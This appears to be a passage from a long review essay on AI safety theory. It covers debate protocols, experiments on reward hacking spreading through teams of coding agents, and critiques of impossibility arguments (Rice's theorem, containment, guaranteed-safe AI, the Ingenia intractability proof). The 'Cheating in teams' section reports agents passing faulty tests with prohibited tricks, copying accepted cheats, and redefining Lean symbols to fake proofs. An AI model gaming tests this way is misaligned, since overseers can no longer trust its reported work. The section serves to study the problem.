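Most of these protocols use two debaters because the judge's rules depend on human opinion. Shamir's theorem requires a task with an exact mathematical definition. It fails in general if the computation can consult a black box, and these papers represent human judgement as a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless constructs efficient single-prover protocols for computations of this kind.

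### Cheating in teams

The theorems on debate assume the debaters have opposing goals. Models in real teams usually share a goal, and often weights, so they may make the same mistakes or copy each other's.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to measure such copying. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed this test, and only a trick the instructions prohibited could pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

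When agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents copied cheats even when the checking was accurate. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy because an accepted cheat looks like permission, and because any cheat shows a method that works when correct code fails. Agents can still see that method after a cheat is rejected, even though it no longer looks permitted.

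How often agents cheat after seeing an accepted cheat depends heavily on the model, so Mawer (2026) is too general in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* when summing up the finding as 94% of AI agents cheating. After one accepted cheat, 58% of agents built on gpt-5.6-terra cheated, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Mawer planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times, and no run copied or removed the cheat. Mawer attributes the difference from Vaid's result to the rules for accepting work, but the choice of model could also explain it. Claude models aren't always more honest, though. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

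Cheating has also spread outside experiments designed to study it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of agents proving theorems in Lean. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, making an unproved conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones. The team soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

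It is hard to tell from such incidents how much the agents influenced each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that read it may already have been more inclined to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter controlled what each agent saw. But most of the experiments used planted cheats, and every task contained a test that honest work couldn't pass.

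Warnings from honest agents limited the spread of cheating in networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings worked less well once the record showed a cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

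Switching to a new agent also reduced how often cheating carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the rate was 39%.

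## The argument that no program can verify an AI's safety

Reviewers and warnings made cheating rarer in Vaid's experiments, but they couldn't rule it out. To do that, a developer would need a check that covers everything a system could do. Several papers argue that no program can do this. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which needs no unproved assumption. But the theorem concerns checkers that must be right about every program anyone could write, and developers only need to check the programs they want to run.

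### From halting to harm

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops. A program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or run forever.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer correctly in every case. Suppose somebody had written one, called Halts. They could then write a program called Contrary that asks Halts about Contrary itself and does the opposite. If Halts answers "it stops", Contrary runs forever, and if Halts answers "it runs forever", Contrary stops. Halts is wrong about Contrary either way. (This is the diagonal argument again.)

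Rice's theorem follows from this. Take the property "never outputs a harmful command", and let "open the floodgates" be a harmful command. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it has this property. To find out whether some program T halts on an input I, we would write a new program, W, with two steps:

1. Run T on I and discard anything it outputs.
2. Output "open the floodgates".

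W reaches step 2 only if T halts, so W is harmful exactly when T halts on I. We could therefore find out whether T halts on I by giving W's code to the checker, without running W. Since no program can solve the halting problem, no such checker exists.

The same proof works for any property of a program's output behaviour that some programs have and others don't. In step 2, we run a program Q that has the property if a program that runs forever without output lacks it, and vice versa. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which a checker can count.

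More time, tools or checkers don't help, because the result is still a program.

### Containment and alignment

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this construction to argue that nobody can reliably contain a machine far more intelligent than people. Their version of W, called HaltHarm, harms humans in its second step. It follows that no program can decide, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will do harm.

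The argument for a single machine depends on the assumptions that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that its language includes an operation that harms people. But if a machine will run any program it receives, and some of those programs do harm, a checker can immediately classify the machine as unsafe. No checker can decide, for every input, whether that input leads to harm.

Even that question matters only under the paper's definition of containment, which requires a controller to stop every harmful run and allow every other run. A controller that blocks every input it can't approve would prevent all the harm, but it wouldn't meet this definition.

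*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects to the assumption itself. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people don't pick programs arbitrarily, and engineers could build an AI that never runs arbitrary ones. Coding agents have since made this reply less convincing, because they routinely write and run new programs. Developers can still run that code with a time limit and no access to anything dangerous.

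Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. When their paper was written, nobody had been able to show whether about 40 tiny programs with five internal states halt. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every five-state program and confirmed the result with a proof checker. The longest-running one that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. The general problem is still undecidable, but the collaboration only had to solve it for these programs.

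Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the containment result on different grounds. Rice's theorem covers what a program outputs, but containment also depends on how the program computes. A program could write a secret into its memory, erase it and output something harmless, and anyone watching the memory would still learn the secret. Fox concludes that containment might be decidable, though he expects that it isn't. This gap in the proof can probably be closed easily. A program that simulates T and then writes the secret into memory leaks it exactly when T halts, so the reduction still works if the simulation doesn't itself reveal the secret.

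Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to a more general property. They assume there is a judge, a program that takes a model's input and output and approves or disapproves. No checker can then decide, for every model, whether the judge would approve all its outputs. But they stress that this result concerns arbitrary models, and they conclude that developers should build systems whose safety they can prove.

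### Three programs and a cautious checker

Suppose a program reads the water level behind a dam, in whole metres, and sends one command. A checker reads the program's instructions without running them. It approves the program only if every command in it is on a list of harmless commands.

| Program | Instructions | Can it do harm? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | If the level is above 20, send "sound the alarm". Otherwise, send "all clear". | No | Approved |
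| B | If the level is above 20, send "open the floodgates". Otherwise, send "all clear". | Yes, at 21 metres | Rejected rightly |
| C | Multiply the level by the next whole number. If the result is odd, send "open the floodgates". Otherwise, send "all clear". | No | Rejected needlessly |

Program C is harmless because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even. The checker doesn't take into account whether numbers are odd or even, so it rejects C because of a command that C can never send.

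This checker always finishes and never approves a harmful program. It is consistent with Rice's theorem because it sometimes rejects safe programs. A rule about even numbers would let it approve C, but no number of extra rules would make it perfect. Any checker of this kind must reject infinitely many safe programs. If it rejected only finitely many, adding them as exceptions would produce the perfect checker that Rice's theorem rules out.

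A programmer whose safe program fails the check can often rewrite it so that it passes. C, for example, does the same thing as a program that always sends "all clear", which the checker would approve. Compilers similarly reject programs when they can't confirm that the types of data match. A checker that rejects everything is also safe, so a checker's value depends on how many useful programs it approves, which Rice's theorem doesn't determine.

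It also does not prevent people from proving things about one particular program. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of C code, behaves as its specification requires.

### What Trakhtenbrot's theorem adds

A language model with a fixed context window and a cap on its output is a finite machine, so its safety is decidable in principle. A program could try every possible prompt and inspect every possible answer. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so no program could check them all in practice.

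Melo and colleagues add that checking one finite computer takes a much bigger one, which would need a still bigger one to check it. That is true of trying every case, but a proof can cover all cases at once. In their own example, the last step of an image classifier squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1, so the output is in that range for every possible image.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to extend the impossibility to finite systems with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a railway map. Trakhtenbrot showed that no program can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. These sentences may refer to "all" or "some" objects, but not to all or some sets of objects.

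His proof is another reduction from the halting problem. If a program halts, a finite table can record its whole run, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. A logical sentence can describe such a table, so that some finite table fits the description exactly when the program halts. A search through larger and larger tables will find a match if the program halts and will otherwise run forever.

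The problem is undecidable because the tables can be of any size. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore rules out a checker that decides, for every safety property, whether it holds on hardware of every finite size, including computers larger than the universe. The theorem doesn't apply to a system with a fixed amount of memory. Gumbau Mezquita concedes this in a corollary, but replies that a guarantee must cover any configuration that the system might modify itself into. Even a self-modifying system has only finitely many configurations if it can never use more than a petabyte of storage. A proof about a single program can also hold for computers of every size, as the proof about program A does.

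For fixed hardware, Gumbau Mezquita also claims that some properties have no sub-exponential check if P ≠ PSPACE. That doesn't follow, because P ≠ PSPACE would only rule out polynomial-time checks. For example, the October refutation of the exponential time hypothesis showed that 3-SAT has a sub-exponential algorithm, but most researchers still expect that it has no polynomial-time one.

Another theorem in the paper states that every bounded checker that accepts flawless evidence will approve some misbehaving system. The proof constructs a system that behaves well on the finite set of inputs the checker tries and badly on all others. This is a sound warning about testing, but Gumbau Mezquita also claims that every practical checker works by trying a finite set of inputs. The checker at the dam is a counterexample, because it approves program A for all water levels without trying any of them.

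The paper's result on self-modification follows from Rice's theorem and has the same gap. No program can determine, for every system, whether the system's next change to itself will keep it safe. A system could still accept only changes that come with a proof of safety, though it would reject some safe ones.

### Building safety in

The proposal by Melo and colleagues takes the cautious checker a step further, because it doesn't analyse the network at all. It has three parts:

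1. Cap the number of tokens per answer and the number of turns an agent can take, so that the system always stops.
2. Run the judge on each output.
3. If the judge disapproves, replace the output with a default that it is known to approve.

The judge approves everything that comes out, whatever the network does. Melo and colleagues also suggest building larger systems from parts proved to have the property, using only operations that preserve it. They want the system to finish in one of around 32 final states, so that specialists can examine each one.

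The caps matter because the judge can't assess an answer that never arrives. But as Melo and colleagues say, halting only makes the safety question decidable, and the AI may still be unsafe.

The proposal assumes somebody can write the judge, but the whole difficulty now lies in writing it. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that several outputs cause together. If an agent closes a valve and later starts a pump, each command may be harmless by itself, but together they could burst a pipe.

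### Stating what safe means

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call proof the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AI at the level of human intelligence or above. They would require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned this idea into a broader research programme with three components:

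- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or at least puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Proponents of this argument say that testing can't guarantee that an AI is safe. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

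Some specifications are fairly easy to write. A translated program should do the same as the original, and a DNA synthesiser shouldn't produce certain pathogens. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases.

If a developer uses a measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of complaints, a capable system might lower that number by discouraging people from complaining. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help draft specifications and find cases where two drafts disagree. They also point out that most approaches to AI safety have to formalise the goal in some way, so the problem isn't specific to theirs.

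### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof about the world model applies to reality only as far as the model is accurate. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, which is the same formula LeCun uses. With an error rate of one in a million, that lower bound is only about 37% for a proof that covers a million steps.

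Attackers have already exploited differences between a proof's model of a system and the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues note that some formally verified systems fell to attacks on the physical properties of their hardware. In one type of attack, a program reads the same row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. This violates an assumption that proofs about software usually make, that memory keeps what the program stored there.

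People are harder to model than memory chips. Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing a set of things a person might do and verifying the system against all of them. The choice of set matters a great deal, because if it includes everything a pedestrian could physically do, a car may have to stay parked to guarantee that it never hits one.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs require fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set. Dickson is therefore extremely sceptical that verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the related objection that verification with a world model only moves the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the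 time working out directly which threats to worry about.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to Hatfield-Dodds, since assumptions that people can read are easier to challenge. They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can plan well enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker's model only has to be right about one route to its goal, which is not enough for a guarantee that must cover every route. People may also be unable to read the AI's own model.

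### The size of networks

Proving things about a neural network is also hard in itself. For example, we might want to prove that a network's output never exceeds 1.5. The network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One neuron outputs x − y if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Another does the same with y − x, and the network outputs the sum of the two.

A fast method computes each neuron's range separately. Each neuron can reach 1, so the method allows a total of 2 and fails to prove the claim. But the neurons are never both above zero, because the second outputs 0 when x is larger than y, and the first outputs 0 when y is larger. Checking these cases separately shows that the total never exceeds 1.

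The fast method is another cautious checker. Splitting into cases makes it more accurate but slower, because each extra neuron can double the number of cases. The problem is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no fast method is exact for every network.

Clever search can still succeed on particular networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 such neurons each, taken from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Later tools handle larger image classifiers and mostly prove local robustness, which means that small changes to an image don't change its label. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, the most advanced results still concern networks orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models.

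Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to require a proof for each action avoids much of this difficulty, because the checker does not have to examine the network's internals. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a proof. This also answers Gumbau Mezquita's claim that only another general AI could adequately supervise a general AI.

Finding the proofs used to be a serious obstacle. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that verifying even simple properties of software took a lot of specialised labour, and they hoped that AI would do much of it. After the 17.4-million-line Lean proof of November 2026, that hope looks much more realistic. The specification and the world model are now the bigger obstacles, since Lean can't check whether either is right.

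### One theorem, two ways to give up

Some people, most prominently the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, cite these results as evidence that control is hopeless. In the introduction to *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he writes that the paper shows the control problem to be unsolvable, but in the next paragraph he writes that nobody knows its status with any confidence.

His conclusion depends heavily on the standard he sets. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. That is a serious argument about how much risk to accept, but it isn't a theorem. Ordinary engineering would also fail a standard of 100% certainty, since no proof about a bridge or an aircraft can rule out a flaw in the model of the world that the proof relies on. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility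 Results in AI*, treat such theorems more modestly, as guidelines, reminders and warnings for people who work on AI safety.

The headline of VladTV's June 2026 interview, *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*, gives Yampolskiy's estimate of the danger. Rice's theorem contains no probabilities, so it can't support this number or any other.

Others go further than the proofs allow. Sawsan Haider writes that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the halting problem and other results "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment". *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Melo and colleagues to support the claim that provable limits undermine the promise of safe AI. Melo and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that provably aligned systems exist and that developers should build them.

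People who think verification isn't worth the effort can also cite this theorem. CSER warned that if the popular accounts of the containment paper were right, it would make sense to move resources away from formal verification. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves encourage this reading by calling existing verification techniques unusable for a superintelligence, partly because its programmers would use a Turing-complete language. But C is also Turing complete if we ignore limits on memory, and seL4, which is written in C, has been verified.

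## The proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that machine learning can't produce a human-like AI in any realistic amount of time. It claims to prove that learning human-like behaviour from examples is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in polynomial time. The proof shows only that no such method can learn every behaviour a short program could produce, and human behaviour may be much easier to learn than that.

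### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof features a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects examples of what people do. Each example pairs a situation with a person's behaviour in it, and Ingenia draws the pairs at random from a distribution D. Situations and behaviours are both written as strings of 0s and 1s, and a situation is at most n bits long.

Ingenia has to use these examples to find a program, no larger than some limit K, that acts like a person in new situations. The program only has to do slightly better than chance. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and people might show any of ten of them in a given situation, a random choice is human-like 1% of the time, so the program has to beat 1%. Its advantage over chance may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Her method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink any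 faster than that. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

Ingenia has advantages that real engineers lack. The examples contain no errors or bias, a program that meets the standard exists, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

The Ingenia theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable all the same. It assumes that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, even one that may flip coins and occasionally make mistakes. (Complexity theorists write this as NP ⊄ BPP. It implies P ≠ NP, and most of them believe both.)

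### Perfect or no better than a coin

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces random strings of n bits, each with a yes/no label, and one of two things is true:

1. Some fast program of size at most k predicts every label correctly.
2. No program of size at most k is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

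The task is to decide which case holds. For n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the permitted advantage in the second case is 1 in 2^100, so the choice is between perfect performance and performance almost no better than a coin flip. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, even though it looks easy. A fast method for it would therefore yield fast methods for every problem in NP.

If Ingenia had a fast learning method, it would solve Perfect-vs-Chance too:

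1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K to k, and run the method many times.
2. Test each resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats a coin flip, and "chance" otherwise.

Suppose the method succeeds once in 1,000 runs, and a successful program is right 50.1% of the time. After 5,000 runs, the chance of at least one success is over 99%, and 100 million fresh examples per program are more than enough to distinguish 50.1% accuracy from 50%. The procedure takes polynomial time, so Ingenia's method can't exist if the assumption above holds.

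The argument depends on the size limit, because a learner that could write programs larger than k might also beat chance in the second case, and the test would no longer separate the two cases. Developers rarely insist on the smallest possible network, but this isn't the proof's main weakness because, if secure ciphers exist, a similar theorem holds for learners allowed to write much larger programs.

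### What the theorem was supposed to show

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and say that existing ones fall short of even Ingenia's low standard. They argue that building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, because a fast way to learn and join the pieces would be a fast way to learn the whole.

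Guest made an equally strong claim to the Dutch-language trade magazine Computable, saying that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AI by machine learning, because we would run out of natural resources long before we got close.

Under the assumption above, NP-hardness rules out polynomial time in the worst case, but it doesn't determine how long the task takes for any particular n or imply that the time grows exponentially.

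### Three doormen

A toy problem shows how much the difficulty of learning depends on the behaviour to be learned. A doorman admits some visitors and turns others away. Each visitor has a badge with 100 positions, each marked or left blank at random. We watch the doorman and try to predict whom he will admit.

| The doorman's rule | Does a short program reproduce it? | What we need to predict new visitors |
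|---|---|---|
| Admit anyone whose badge has a mark in one particular position | Yes | About 17 examples |
| Follow a list made by flipping a coin for every possible badge | No | The list itself |
| Follow a machine that scrambles the marks with a secret 128-bit key and lights up green or red | Yes | The key |

With the first doorman, each visitor lets us rule out about half of the remaining positions. After 17 visitors, the chance that any wrong position still fits is below 0.1%. With the second doorman, a billion visitors cover fewer than one in 10^21 of the possible badges, and we can only guess about the rest.

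The theorem is about doormen like the third. A few hundred visitors give us enough information to identify the key, but if the cipher has no weakness, we can find it only by trying keys. Trying them all would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion keys per second. A code interpreter or a team of agents wouldn't help much, but a colleague who told us the key would.

No fast method can learn every behaviour that has a short program, because some of these behaviours resemble the third doorman's. We can still learn the first doorman's rule quickly.

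### Human behaviour is one distribution

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identified this gap in a reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), which points out that the letter D has two meanings in the original paper. In the main text, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviours. In the appendix, D can be any distribution, because the learning method has to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof uses the second meaning to reach a conclusion that depends on the first.

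The proof only allows distributions whose examples a program can generate in polynomial time. Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and colleagues imply this restriction is significant. But it does little to single out human behaviour, because the third doorman satisfies it too.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one satisfiability problem hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. If every condition in that problem involves only two variables, a fast algorithm can solve it. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For example, people who play chess mostly make legal moves, and people who write English mostly write grammatical sentences.

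The same objection applies to the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty real engineers face because Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than theirs, but the requirement to handle every distribution may make it far harder.

One possible defence of the proof is that people can follow any procedure with pen and paper, including a cipher, so human behaviour contains some of the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can carry out arbitrary procedures in their heads. If they write down the intermediate steps, those steps may make the procedure easier to learn, and training data may already include code for it. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody can predict the output, but that failure isn't interesting, because another person watching would also fail and we wouldn't conclude that the observer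 lacked a human mind.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026) notes that no universal definition exists even for informal use. The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions that a learner brings to the data. Our guess that the doorman looks at a single position is one. Convolutional networks learn well from photographs partly because their design suits the structure of images. Perhaps nobody will ever find a bias that suits human behaviour as a whole, but no theorem rules it out. (Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable either.)

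Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process has already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, because intractability concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and evolution only had to succeed at one size.

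### Tasks that models have already learned

If the proof did show that human behaviour can't be learned, it would also show that computers can't learn to recognise objects in photographs, because every step would still hold if we replaced "what a person does in situation s" with "the object in photograph s". But in 2012 a neural network learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

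Van Rooij and colleagues have a possible answer to this example. They include perception among the capacities that machine learning can't reproduce, and cite evidence that neural networks don't see as people do. But that answer doesn't work for Guerzhoy's second example, which is deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same substitution would "prove" that this can't be learned, although a very simple learner can do it.

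*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, also published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. The same year, van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* without citing the reply. They wrote that the sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI this way. In a Radboud University news item about the paper, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij said that technology companies "won't even be able to get close".

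The paper concedes in a footnote that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", though not across all domains. That is a sensible description of what models can do, but the distinction doesn't follow from the theorem, which treats both a narrow task and the whole of human life as samples from some distribution D. If narrow tasks are learnable, it is because they have structure that the worst case lacks. The proof leaves open whether human behaviour as a whole has enough structure to be learnable too.

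### The forecast in late 2026

Two years is too short to test a forecast about decades, but the claim that existing systems miss Ingenia's standard is easier to assess. Suppose a reply has ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows 10^40 replies, and that a million billion of them would be natural answers to "How was your weekend?" A random reply would be human-like once in 10^25 attempts. Any current chatbot gives human-like replies far more often. The standard concerns all large n, so no finite test can settle whether a system meets it, but typed conversation shows no sign of the failure that van Rooij and colleagues describe.

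Some models now meet a much higher standard. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people talk to a human and a machine and say which was which. With suitable prompts, three AI systems were judged human at least half the time, so the judges did no better than chance. The conversations were short, and Jones and Bergen question how well the test measures intelligence.

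Longer or different tests may still show which participant is the machine. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), 647 raters compared choices that people and a language model had made in economic games. In most games the raters couldn't pick out the model's choices, but they usually could once they also saw its written reasons.

Van Rooij and colleagues expect results like this. They write that if you think your AI is very human-like, "you are not testing it critically enough". Careful testing is good advice, but a detectable difference between an AI and humans isn't evidence for the theorem, which concerns systems that can barely beat random behaviour. The advice also makes the forecast hard to refute, because whenever a system passes a test, someone can say it was the wrong test.

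Later results have gone against their prediction that performance "cannot scale up". By November 2026, AI systems had written computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures and could finish some software tasks that take a person a week. These systems may not be human-like, since few mathematicians write 17 million lines of Lean, but they can match or exceed human ability at hard tasks without imitating people closely. Developers also train models on whether their answers pass tests, which gives the models information beyond the samples of human behaviour that Ingenia has.

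Van Rooij and Guest also argue that nobody can automate cognitive science, because generating theories is provably intractable. *Closing the Empirical Loop* (2026) describes an AI system that conceived, ran and analysed an online psychology experiment with 288 people, then wrote the paper. This took about 17 hours of running time, not counting data collection, and little human oversight. The system did the same for two other studies. Its developers say its creative theory development still needs work. Van Rooij and Guest can still reasonably argue that running experiments isn't the same as explaining the mind, but that argument is about current systems and what counts as an explanation, and the Ingenia theorem doesn't strengthen it.
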